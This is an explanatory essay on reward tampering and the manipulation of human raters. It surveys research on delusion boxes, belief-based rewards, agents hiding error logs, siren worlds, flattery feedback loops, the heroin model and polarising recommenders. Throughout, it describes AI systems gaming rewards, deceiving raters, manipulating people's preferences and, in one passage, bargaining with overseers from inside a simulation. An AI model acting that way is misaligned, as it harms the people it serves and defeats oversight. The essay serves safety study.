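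The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. Çağatan and Zhao turned these worlds into text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and tested four models from 2025. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini had an average visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while GPT-4.1-mini had 10.72 and 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both.

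As Çağatan and Zhao note, the gaps for the GPT models are consistent with the models using the bucket. But the prompts didn't mention tomatoes, rewards or any goal, so a model could have stood under the bucket without understanding the effect. In a different world from the same set, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct its task raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, which suggests that some failures came from confusion about the task. The tomato result shows that observed and intended reward can easily diverge, but it is weak evidence that the models were seeking the illusion.

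### Hibbard's reply: care about the world, not the view

Hibbard looked for a remedy by examining his own motives. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), he writes that his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness by his mental model rather than by anything he can see. A film deludes his senses, but he knows that it is make-believe and doesn't change his model of the real world.

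He proposed to build agents in the same way. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the hidden states of the world, and the sum weights each history by its probability given what the agent has done and seen. The weights must depend on the agent's actions so that an agent that has switched on the box can take this into account and not treat what it sees afterwards as evidence about the world. Ring and Orseau's results don't contradict this, because the utility functions of their deluded agents ignored actions.

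In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the world contains a hidden switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. It can watch the switch on a display, but can also make the display show whatever it likes. By watching honestly, it gets three predictions in four right for certain and has an even chance on the other, for an average of

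(3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

An agent rewarded for matching the switch leaves the display alone, because if it kept control of the display, it would lose track of the switch and average 0.5. An agent rewarded for matching the display would take control of it, since it could then make the display agree with every prediction and score 1 each time.

This works only if the world is partly unpredictable, because an agent that has learned a perfect model of a deterministic world gains nothing from further observation and so loses nothing by corrupting its observations. Designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in whatever model it develops. The agent may fail if nothing in the model matches the description.

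The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but argues that inaccurate models would cause much simpler failures first, as when somebody mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head. That is true of a model that is bad in general, but an agent's model could be accurate about physical objects and still be wrong about whether its owner is content.

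Hibbard acknowledged that two examples are not a general proof. He did prove that his kind of agent would not rewrite its own utility function to make self-delusion attractive, but only by assuming that the environment can't read or write the agent's program. Ring and Orseau drop that assumption in their survival argument.

### Which part of the world?

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a short formal version of Hibbard's argument. They divide the state of the world into the delusion d, meaning whatever the agent has done to its own reward signal, and the inner state s, meaning everything else. If utility depends only on s, the value of an action a is

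V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

where B(s | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to s. The delusion has dropped out of the formula, so the agent can't gain by deluding itself. They compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people the most pleasant delusions at the cost of making them useless to the real world. A reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine and an agent with this kind of utility function would not.

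The result depends on the utility function ignoring d. Everitt and Hutter give a counterexample in which utility is defined over the state of the world but equals the reward the altered sensor reports. The household assistant would have the same flaw if its goal were for the owner's app to display a 1. The display is part of the world, and the assistant could tamper with it while knowing exactly what it shows.

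The incentive to tamper also returns if the designers let the agent learn its utility function from its reward. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess program considers it twice as likely that losing is bad (−1) as that losing is good (+1). It can either reach a neutral position, worth 0 on both theories, or lose, which is worth −1/3 by its current beliefs. But if it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, the evidence will fit only the theory that losing is good. A program that judges this plan by its later beliefs values it at 1, so it will choose to lose and rig the sensor.

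### Rewards based on beliefs

A reward function could in principle avoid rewarding the fake diamonds by checking the agent's whole history. It could give a reward only if the agent took one step up, one step right and then stopped, which is the best way to deliver the real diamond. But anyone who could write that function could program the moves directly.

Everitt and Hutter therefore develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. Instead of the camera's picture, the reward function receives the agent's belief state, which summarizes what the agent has inferred about the world. In the diamond grid, the agent starts with a clear lens and can clear it again later, so a model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it keeps track of the real diamond, even while pictures cover the lens. To be rewarded for believing that the diamond is in the goal area, the agent has to move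 it there.

An agent might still try to edit its beliefs. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that finds where its memory stores its belief about the mess and overwrites that belief with the most rewarding one. The robot could also replace the program that updates its beliefs. They leave open whether an agent that reasons perfectly would have an incentive to do either.

Everitt and Hutter propose making the agent judge all its plans by its current predictive model. A plan to edit its memory then gains nothing, because the current model predicts that the mess will still be there. The agent should also plan as if it will use this model to choose all its future actions. If it instead considers that retraining might change its choices, it may have a reason to prevent the retraining.

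With this design, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Two further conditions are needed for the rewards to encourage the intended task:

- The reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might write 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second.
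- The observations have to reveal, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task. Otherwise its beliefs have no reason to represent that.

These conditions are hard to meet with a large neural network, because its designers may not be able to read its internal states. But keeping the predictive model stable at least makes the beliefs interpretable in principle.

### An accurate belief about a changed person

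Suppose the household assistant meets all these conditions, and its utility is the owner's satisfaction according to its model of her. It has no reason to fake her score or deceive itself about her mood, but it may still predict that gradually lowering her expectations would make her more satisfied. That prediction may be correct, in which case the safeguard has no delusion to remove. In the formula above, she belongs to the inner state s, the part of the world the agent is meant to change.

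Hibbard found the same motive when he applied model-based utility to human values, so his design for that case uses the values people held at an earlier time. A better world model doesn't weaken the motive, and it helps the agent predict which changes to a person would work.

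## How could an agent arrange surroundings in which people are easily satisfied?

An agent can make people easier to satisfy by changing the surroundings in which they judge it. It could stage a scene so that a person with ordinary standards sees something better than what is there. It could narrow her life until she wants little except what the agent can easily supply. It could also put her in a simulated world or create other people who are easier to please. Researchers have observed staging in a trained system. The other arrangements are still hypothetical, although one researcher suspects that social media already does something similar to narrowing people's lives.

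### Staging the scene

When the household assistant pushes the laundry into a wardrobe, it changes what the owner sees, but not what she wants or how she reports it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar case, in which a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, by blocking the camera's view of it. OpenAI and DeepMind had trained the hand with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

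The raters in the grasping task wanted the right thing but, as *AI Finds A Way* explains, they saw the scene from only one angle. Once they had preferred clips in which the hand happened to block the view, the learned reward function would give that position a higher reward and training would reinforce it, even if the hand had no plan to deceive them. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

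Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed raters with partial views more generally. Suppose a sequence of events s takes place and the rater sees only O(s), such as a log file or a photograph. She forms a belief B about what happened and judges what she sees by the average value of the events that could explain it:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here G is the true value of a sequence, and the sum covers every sequence s′ that she considers possible. Standard training from comparisons assumes that she saw everything, so it treats G_obs as G. As a result, the agent maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, when its designers wanted it to maximise J, the average of G.

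The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. This definition depends only on results, so a policy can meet it without any intention to deceive.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The rater sees only the log. Installing the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the rater considers a hidden failure worse than an open one by 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the true averages are

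open: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5

hidden: 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3

The agent should therefore log its errors. But after a hidden failure, the log mentions only the driver, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there, for a value of 1. If the rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely, she values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for an open failure. Hiding errors then appears to be worth

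0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5

This is 1.5 more than its true value and 1 more than honest logging, so training selects the policy that hides errors.

A more suspicious rater could prevent this. She prefers honest logging if she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding it. That threshold is about 83% when r = 1 and 50% when r = 5.

But a rater's suspicion can also make the agent's work worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the driver and stop, which has a value of 1. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure would value that log at −4.4. Openly attempting the installation has an average value of −2.5, which looks better to her than stopping. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and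 colleagues call this overjustification. The policy makes the rater underestimate the agent less, but it lowers the true value of the agent's work.

They prove that these are the only two ways for training to go wrong in their model, provided that the events fully determine what the rater sees. For any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. If training selects a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, this difference must be larger than it is for the best policy. So either overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation is lower, which is overjustification.

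The model leaves out some of what real agents and raters do. The rater's values never change, and the agent can't speak to her, so it can hide the laundry but can't claim to have washed it. On the other hand, an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would make no error on average, even without looking at the log. Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model.

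They also trained small agents on the choices of a simulated rater. In the 50% case above, the agent learned to hide its errors even when the training algorithm had a correct model of what the rater believed. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices couldn't reveal how much she valued each kind of success separately. The algorithm could therefore assign a high reward to success with suppressed errors.

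### Narrowing what a person wants

In a hypothetical case from Kumar and colleagues, the assistant instead encourages its owner to depend on addictive games. This changes what she wants but can leave her view of the house accurate. The assistant needs no unusual abilities to do this, since its available actions include moving a mouse cursor and sending text to an application.

The games make her preferences more predictable, and that alone can raise the reward, even if she enjoys each evening no more than before. Suppose she wants one of four things every evening, each equally often, and one of them is a game. The assistant can prepare only one. She gives it 0.9 if it guesses right and 0.5 if it doesn't, so its average is

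0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6

If she comes to want the game nine evenings in ten, the assistant can prepare it every time and average

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

A game every evening is still worth only 0.6 on average by her original preferences. The extra 0.26 comes entirely from changing those preferences.

The surroundings in this arrangement are real but poorer than they could be. The assistant might also stop passing on invitations, so that the game is the best option she knows of. Her ratings wouldn't reveal the loss, because she can't rate invitations she never sees. Lang and colleagues point to this problem in recommendation systems, where users' feedback doesn't depend on the items the system left out.

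Kumar and colleagues use a corruption function to represent both false information and altered preferences. It measures the difference between the preferences a user reports and her idealized ones, and depends on both her state of mind and biases in the information she has. But false information is easier to correct than altered preferences. Opening the wardrobe would correct the owner's belief about the laundry, much as the white lines corrected the raters' view of the robot hand, but an owner who sincerely prefers the game may have no false belief to correct.

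This example remains hypothetical. The closest suggestion of a real case is Stuart Russell's 2019 hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to get more "likes". Everitt and Hutter would count this as reward tampering by present-day systems, but only if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are meant to provide useful content.

### Simulated worlds and new people

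Everitt and Hutter give virtual reality as a real example of tampering with the inputs to a reward function, since people use it partly to fool their own brains into reacting as if they were somewhere more interesting. People normally choose to wear a headset and can take it off. A capable agent might build a simulation that its owner couldn't leave or recognise, with a spotless house and delightful neighbours, and collect a score of 1 from her every evening. The simulation would replace everything she sees, and after some years it would probably change much of what she wants.

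An agent could also leave its present raters alone and create new ones. Suppose the reward is the average satisfaction of everyone alive, and ten people each have a satisfaction of 0.6. If the agent creates 90 people who are perfectly content with anything, the average rises to

(10 × 0.6 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 0.96

The first ten people are no better off. This changes who the raters are and needn't affect what any existing person sees, wants or reports.

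Hibbard blocked this in his 2014 book by counting only the people who exist when the agent starts to act. But a fixed list goes out of date as people are born and die. He suggested letting the people already on the list decide by consensus who else counts as human. He also suggested scoring anyone who dies as 0, so that the agent gains nothing from the deaths of dissatisfied people.

He also considered a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls, under which the agent would maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. Creating contented people wouldn't help the agent then, since it can't raise the minimum. But if the agent removes dead people from the calculation, it may gain by letting the least satisfied person die. If it scores them as 0 instead, one death could hold the minimum at 0 whatever the agent does for everyone else.

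Hibbard also has the agent show possible futures to simulated people, who judge them by the values that the real people held before the agent acted. Each simulated person gives a future a score between 0 and 1 but explores only a short interval at its end, through pictures and sounds that the agent's own software generates. The future with the highest score might therefore be the one that makes the best impression in that short interval.

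### Worlds that pass inspection

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) examines this danger with a thought experiment. An evil superintelligence can only propose future worlds, each with a plan for creating it. People inspect a world and decide whether to carry out the plan. The AI presents everything honestly, so it controls only which worlds to show. It proposes a "siren world", which is irresistible to the inspectors but contains terrible suffering where they don't look. It can do this because a universe is far more complicated than any inspection of it.

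The argument doesn't require an evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for the world that scores best on inspection may find one that nobody designed. One objection is that a happy world is easier to produce than a siren world, which needs extra machinery to conceal its misery. Good worlds should therefore outnumber siren worlds among the high scorers.

Armstrong answers that good worlds would also lose to "marketing worlds", which put all their resources into looking good and need not conceal any evil. He imagines two superintelligences competing for a high score from an outside observer. One looks after people who are happy independently of it, while the other controls puppets that can display any emotion on demand, so it can produce whatever the observer measures. Adding more tests doesn't solve this, because the search then selects for worlds that pass those tests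 too.

The danger grows with the number of worlds searched. Suppose one possible world in a billion is a siren world, and siren worlds always outscore the rest. A random sample of 1,000 worlds has about a one-in-a-million chance of including at least one siren world. A sample of a billion has a 63% chance, and a sample of a trillion almost certainly includes one. Armstrong guesses that a random search would need to cover at least a trillion worlds to find good ones, so a search wide enough to find a good world may also find a siren world.

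He prefers to settle for a good enough world, for instance by choosing at random among the acceptable ones. Another option is to compare only the outcomes of a few realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2²⁵ (about 33 million) possible worlds, which are unlikely to include a marketing world as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself optimises for approval.

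One commenter on the post objected that nobody has the computing power to search through universes, and thought a dangerous AI was more likely to market itself as a friendly one. The reply described a more practical case, in which people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its plan, glance at the result, and approve or reject the plan. The AI then needs only one plan whose consequences look good at a glance. Like the robot hand, the AI changes what the raters see, but here they would approve the plan before anyone experienced the results.

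### Enclosing oneself or enclosing the rater

An agent can stage a scene or build a simulated world to control what the rater sees. Unlike an agent in a delusion box, which distorts its own observations, this agent can usually still observe the real world accurately. In Everitt and Hutter's diamond grid, for example, the agent and the reward function have separate cameras.

Being able to see clearly could greatly increase an agent's total reward. Suppose the household assistant gets a reward of 0.7 a day for honest service, 1 if it rigs the camera it also uses to find its way around, and 0.95 if its owner lives in a pleasant simulation. Each night, a fire or flood has a 0.1% chance of destroying the assistant if it can see the house, and a 5% chance if it can't because it has rigged the camera. Over 100 days, its expected total reward is about 67 from honest service, 20 from rigging the camera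 and 90 from enclosing the owner in the simulation.

The contrast doesn't apply to a delusion box that replaces only the reward. The table compares the arrangements on this point.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Does the agent lose information? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion box | The agent's own inputs | Yes, unless it can replace the reward alone | Small simulations in which experimenters supplied the box |
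| Staged scene | What the rater sees | Not necessarily | Observed in a simulated robot hand |
| Narrowed life | What the rater wants | No | Hypothetical |
| Simulated world | Everything the rater sees, and perhaps later what she wants | No | Hypothetical |
| New people | Who the raters are | No | Hypothetical |
| Siren world | What raters see of a plan | No | Thought experiment |

*AI Finds A Way* describes a trained system, CycleGAN, that stored information that it could use but its evaluator couldn't, although the evaluator was a program and not a person. CycleGAN learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs, while a second network checked whether the maps looked real. It hid details of each photograph in the map as a nearly invisible pattern. In one case, the map showed a plain grey patch where a roof should have been, yet the system used that patch to restore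 every black dot on the roof.

Enclosing a rater has drawbacks that a delusion box avoids. The agent has to keep the illusion consistent for a person who can walk around, ask questions and talk to friends, and it has to keep watching her to know whether the illusion is working. It may also depend on her for information. An assistant that relies on its owner to tell it which pipes are leaking loses that help if it moves her into a simulation with perfect plumbing. It therefore has some reason to keep her view of the pipes accurate, but that reason doesn't extend to things it doesn't need her to report, such as the state of the laundry.

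Designers could instead control the agent's surroundings. Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) proposes running a new AI in a simulated world so that people can study its behaviour. The AI might work out that it is in a simulation and leave those people a message, offering to act for them in the real world if they change the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore proposes that nobody look at the simulation until it has finished, and that the AI get no utility from anything after that point. People would then read any such offer too late to give the AI anything it values.

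## How can manipulation of raters reinforce itself?

An agent that manipulates a rater can make its next manipulation more profitable. An owner who has come to enjoy the household assistant's flattery, for example, will reward more of it. A self-reinforcing reward channel is a reward channel in which behaviour that distorts the reward makes the same behaviour pay more later. The phrase is a description and not an established technical term. Three loops can contribute to the effect:

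- In the learning loop, manipulation earns a high reward, so training makes the agent manipulate more often.
- In the rater loop, manipulation changes a person, who then rates later manipulation more generously.
- In the retraining loop, developers retrain a reward model on that person's judgements, and the model then rewards the same behaviour towards other users.

The learning loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which can make manipulation more common without increasing its reward. A flattering message that earns a reward of 0.9 today could still earn 0.9 after the agent has sent a thousand of them. Suppose honest answers earn 0.7, and each round of training multiplies the odds of an answer by e raised to the power of its reward. The ratio of flattering to honest answers then grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, per round. If flattery starts as 1% of answers, it reaches 50% after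 23 rounds and 99% after 46. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings went through a loop of this kind.

### Changing one person, then everyone else

To see the rater loop in numbers, suppose the assistant earns 0.7 every evening for honest work. It could flatter the owner instead, which earns

0.5 + 0.4x

where x runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much she has come to depend on praise. She starts at 0, and each evening of flattery closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1. Flattery then earns 0.50 on the first evening, followed by 0.58, 0.64, 0.695 and 0.74. It beats honest work from the fifth evening, and by the ninth its total is ahead as well, at 6.37 compared with 6.30. In the long run it approaches 0.9 an evening.

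Even an assistant that cares only about tonight's score might flatter her a few times by chance while it is exploring. After four such evenings, x is about 0.59, and flattery scores higher than honest work that same evening. From then on, the learning loop reinforces flattery without the assistant having to plan.

The retraining loop involves more people. Suppose 100 users each compare the same number of flattering and honest answers, and at first they choose the flattering one 45% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices scores flattery 0.20 below honesty. Then an early version of the assistant changes 20 of the users, who now choose flattery 90% of the time. The developer retrains the reward model on everyone's choices, and the share for flattery is now

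0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 45% = 54%

The reward model now scores flattery above honesty. It gives an answer the same score whoever the user is, so the next version of the assistant flatters all 100 people. Suppose the flattery changes a fifth of the people it hasn't yet changed in each further round.

| Reward model | Changed users, out of 100 | Choices that favour flattery | Flattery's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
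| Original | 0 | 45% | −0.20 |
| First retraining | 20 | 54% | 0.16 |
| Second retraining | 36 | 61% | 0.46 |
| Third retraining | 49 | 67% | 0.71 |

After the first retraining, 80 people get flattery although most of their own choices still favour honesty. With these numbers, the reward model starts to favour flattery once the assistant has changed more than one user in nine.

### The heroin model

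Manipulation can reinforce itself even if nobody gives a score. An AI that infers what a person wants from her behaviour can change that behaviour and then treat the change as evidence of what she wants. Armstrong's post *Heroin model* gives a small example modelled on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to infer them from what she does. The AI treats those preferences as a historical fact that it cannot alter, so it would seem to have no reason to manipulate her.

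The AI can either force heroin on her or leave her alone. If it forces the drug on her, she will desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, she will make a moderate effort to avoid it. The AI considers five simple theories about what she wants, from strongly wanting heroin, written U(++), to strongly wanting to avoid it, written U(−−). It also considers 20 compound theories, in which her wishes depend on what the AI does. For example, U(++,−) means that she strongly wants heroin if the AI has forced it on her and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Satisfying a strong wish is worth 2 and a mild one 1, while frustrating them is worth −2 and −1.

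At first the AI knows little about people but has sensible prior beliefs. It gives a probability of 0.45 to U(−−) and the same to U(−), which leaves 0.1 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.1 went to the theory most favourable to heroin, the expected values would be

force: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

refrain: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

So the AI leaves her alone. Now suppose that before it acts, it learns exactly how she would behave in each case. It assumes that she is rational, meaning that her actions always reveal her real wishes. Only U(++,−) fits both behaviours, and the new values are

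force: 2

refrain: 1

The AI therefore forces heroin on her. By its own account it has satisfied the preferences she had all along.

The modelling error is to assume that she is rational. The drug overwrites her wishes, so she would seek more heroin after the injection whatever she wanted before. An AI that understood this would learn nothing about her original wishes from the addiction, only from her avoiding heroin when left alone. That avoidance rules out U(−−) but fits U(−) and a few compound theories. With the same prior beliefs, forcing the drug on her would then be worth at most about −0.45, compared with 1 for refraining.

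More observation can't correct the error, because any behaviour looks rational under a sufficiently complicated set of preferences. Her actions would be the same whether heroin replaced what she wants or she had always wanted heroin on condition that she was already taking it. The AI in the example predicts her actions perfectly but behaves worse than it did with less information.

One reader objected in the comments on *Heroin model* that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Her behaviour after the injection shows what she prefers from then on, but not whether that branch is better for her than the one without it. If the AI subtracted 1,000 from every outcome in which it forces the drug, it would predict the same behaviour but wouldn't force the drug, since −998 is less than 1. Armstrong agreed that the AI needs some rule for comparing the branches. He had been thinking of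 an AI that takes strong craving as a sign of high reward. The reader asked why craving isn't equally good evidence that going without heroin feels terrible, and Armstrong conceded the point. The example therefore shows that treating preferences as fixed doesn't by itself prevent manipulation, but it doesn't prove that every AI of this type would force the drug.

The example becomes a loop if the AI keeps asking questions. Armstrong suggests that it could choose any reward function r and offer the addicted person more heroin for saying that r is her true one. Her answer counts as evidence for r if she is assumed to be rational. The first manipulation therefore makes the next one easier. His *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes a similar result without drugs, in which an AI turns someone into a "yes-man" who agrees to anything. This would help an AI with almost any goal, because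 it has to change the person only once to get approval for everything that follows.

### When the person's reward function changes

The AI in the heroin model misunderstands what the drug does. But an AI that understands exactly how it would change someone may still gain by doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. A standard Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP has five parts:

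- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions available to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the state s′ and the cognitive state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value of that step according to someone in the cognitive state θ

An action can therefore change both the world and the person's standard for judging it. If the objective scores each step by the standard she holds at that step, the AI maximises the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) over all steps t.

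In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. His judgements are as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | Value of leaving him alone | Value of showing him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Over H steps, leaving him alone gives the AI a total reward of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, the AI gets more reward by leaving him alone (20 versus 0). Over three, it gets more by influencing him (100 versus 30), and over 30 the gap grows to 2,800 versus 300. By Bob's original standards, the same 30 steps of conspiracy theories would be worth −3,000.

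Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic settings in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot change back after switching from one to the other. If the AI can reach a higher average reward per step after the switch than the best it can reach without it, then influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon, however much reward the AI gives up at first. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic applies.

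Learning Bob's reward function once and judging everything by it protects him if the developers learn it while he is in his natural state. If they learn it after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way, and will influence him again if he drifts back to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help either, because the influenced Bob will ask for more of the same.

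The paper's numbers were chosen to show that such cases can exist, not to measure how common they are. They also don't show whether the influence is bad. The same table describes a tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise, and who is glad once she has started.

### A recommender that polarised its simulated users

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and news sites, are a natural place to look for the rater loop. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise the same kind of total as Bob's AI, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Kasirzadeh and Evans (*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, 2023) tested whether a learning algorithm would learn to exploit this.

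Their recommender shows a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click. It can see how often the user has clicked on each source, but not her preferences, which are her probabilities of clicking on an article from each source. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others, and a "centrist" starts at 0.4 for centrist articles and 0.2 for each of the others. The recommender was trained on five such users.

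The simulation also has a polarisation rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the result capped at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, with heavy simplification, on research which found that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

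The incentive is easy to see in an illustration. A recommender that shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that each right-wing article raised her interest in left-wing ones by about 8%. Eight of them would then bring her close to the maximum, and the expected total would be about

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3

The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation by trial and error. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version that provably converges on the best policy, then ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their preferences. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these rarely got clicks. It then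 showed mostly left-wing articles until the end. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on four users who were not used in training. The polarisation rule didn't apply to the centrist, who got the articles he already liked.

A much cruder recommender did almost as well. It chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the source that had earned the most clicks per article. So manipulation earned little more reward than a policy that polarised users only by accident, yet the algorithm kept learning it in repeated training runs. This is good evidence that an algorithm can find a way to change people without anyone pointing it out, but it doesn't show how easily real people change, because the experimenters built in the polarisation rule.

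### Tampering with the user or with the reward function

Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that user tampering has a different causal structure from tampering with a reward function. An agent that tampers with a reward function changes how the function scores a given outcome, as when the agent in Everitt and Hutter's grid makes rocks worth +1. In the recommender, a click is always worth 1, but the probability that the user will click changes. In the causal influence diagram, the recommendation affects the user's preferences, which affect the next state of the world, which in turn affects the reward. They therefore call this "transition tampering", after the rule that governs transitions between states.

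The distinction affects which remedies can work. Several proposals against reward-function tampering assume a correct set of reward parameters that the agent's actions don't change and that has no direct effect on the states the agent encounters next. A user's preferences meet neither condition, because recommendations change them and they determine whether she clicks, which the recommender needs to observe to learn.

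One remedy that could carry over in theory is to model the user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. But a user who later became interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting articles that match her old interests, unless developers could distinguish her natural changes from those the recommender induced.

User tampering is reward tampering in the broad sense, but an engineer could fully protect the code that counts clicks without changing the incentive to polarise users.

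### What happens on real platforms?

Two large field experiments published in 2026 are relevant to parts of the loop. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

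Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. Of the users who moved to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off keep following the accounts it led them to. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, since the participants had already been exposed to the algorithm.

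The X experiment supports the claim that a ranking algorithm can change people in ways that outlast it. But it found no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party), the closest real counterpart to the effect in the simulation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately raised or lowered such hostility by moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed. Neither experiment shows that an algorithm changed people because their new opinions would make them click more.

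The other experiment concerns what a recommender learns from people's reactions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. In a sample of 200,000 people, half of them from that group, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

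Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. Those people's responses to the reminders revealed an interest it hadn't detected, and it kept showing them related videos afterwards. On this reading, the recommender was responding to an existing preference rather than creating one. The experiment shows that briefly changing what people see can alter what a recommender shows them for weeks, which is one link in the loop. It doesn't show manipulation, and the platform's staff, not the algorithm, had chosen the videos. Viewing records have the same ambiguity as the behaviour in the heroin model, because someone who had always liked celebrities and someone who had just acquired the taste could leave similar records.

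The field evidence supports several individual steps in the feedback loop that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated. None of the experiments here has shown a deployed recommender learning to change its users because the changed users yield more reward.

### What can break a loop?

The rater loop weakens if people recover between manipulations. In the flattery example, if the owner loses more than a sixth of her dependence on praise every night, flattery never earns more reward than honest work.

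Saturation also stops a loop from growing, but it doesn't undo the damage. Flattery can't earn more than 0.9 in that example, and a simulated reader's click probability can't rise above 0.75. Each further manipulation adds less, but an agent that has reached the ceiling still has reason to keep the person in that state.

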